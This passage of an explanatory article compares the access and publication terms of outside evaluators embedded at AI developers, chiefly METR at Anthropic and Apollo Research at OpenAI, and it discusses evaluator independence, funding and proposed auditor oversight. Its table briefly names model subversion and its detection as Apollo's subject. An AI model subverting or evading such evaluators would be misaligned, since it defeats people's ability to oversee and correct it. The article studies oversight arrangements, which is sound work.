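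METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
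| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Subversion by models, and its detection |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff authorised by OpenAI; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Material off limits | Three named categories | Material outside the agreed scope, or withheld on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories | Redactions of confidential information; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
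| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

Under these terms, METR is better placed to find an omission at Anthropic than Apollo is at OpenAI, because METR can follow a lead from a conversation to another team's records without first showing that the lead concerns subversion. But a developer can promise broad access and still be slow to answer requests, so METR's eventual report will be better evidence of its actual access than the announcement is. METR has said that the report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access.

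Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company has three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise publicly.
3. Evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

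Readers who see that "independent evaluators reviewed the model" should ask which tier the evaluators were in, because a reviewer who needs approval to publish can find an omission and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the state authority that bank examiners have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some areas unreviewed.

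Six people can't read everything produced by a company running 30,000 agents, but they could still get a good estimate of how common omissions are, because the size of the random sample they need hardly depends on the size of the company. A busy team may instead check whatever is easiest to reach and treat it as a sample of the whole. METR could avoid this by publishing how it chose the runs it examined and which kinds of operation it did not examine.

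### Independence and pay

Auditors who depend on a developer for money may be reluctant to report that it left something out. Under Anthropic's stated standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of this standard most clearly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But it still needs developers to give it access, which gives it a reason to be tactful and affected some of its drafting on the Hugging Face breach.

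Developers worry that evaluators who work with several companies could carry secrets to competitors, which is why Anthropic withholds most details of its architecture. The METR team at Anthropic is also separated from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice when one company has recorded a kind of operation that another has left out.

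Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better than paying the evaluator itself.

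Accenture may be too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose work if a harsh report made those customers more cautious. Goodfire has a similar difficulty at OpenAI. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

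Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and requiring people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also suggest standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, they want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. The body's standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

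If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, a company could not choose its auditor or threaten to stop paying it. The company could still refuse to show the auditor its run logs unless a law or contract required it to. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits with access to all reasonably necessary materials. An auditor there could argue that this includes a complete list of runs, because tracing is impossible without one.
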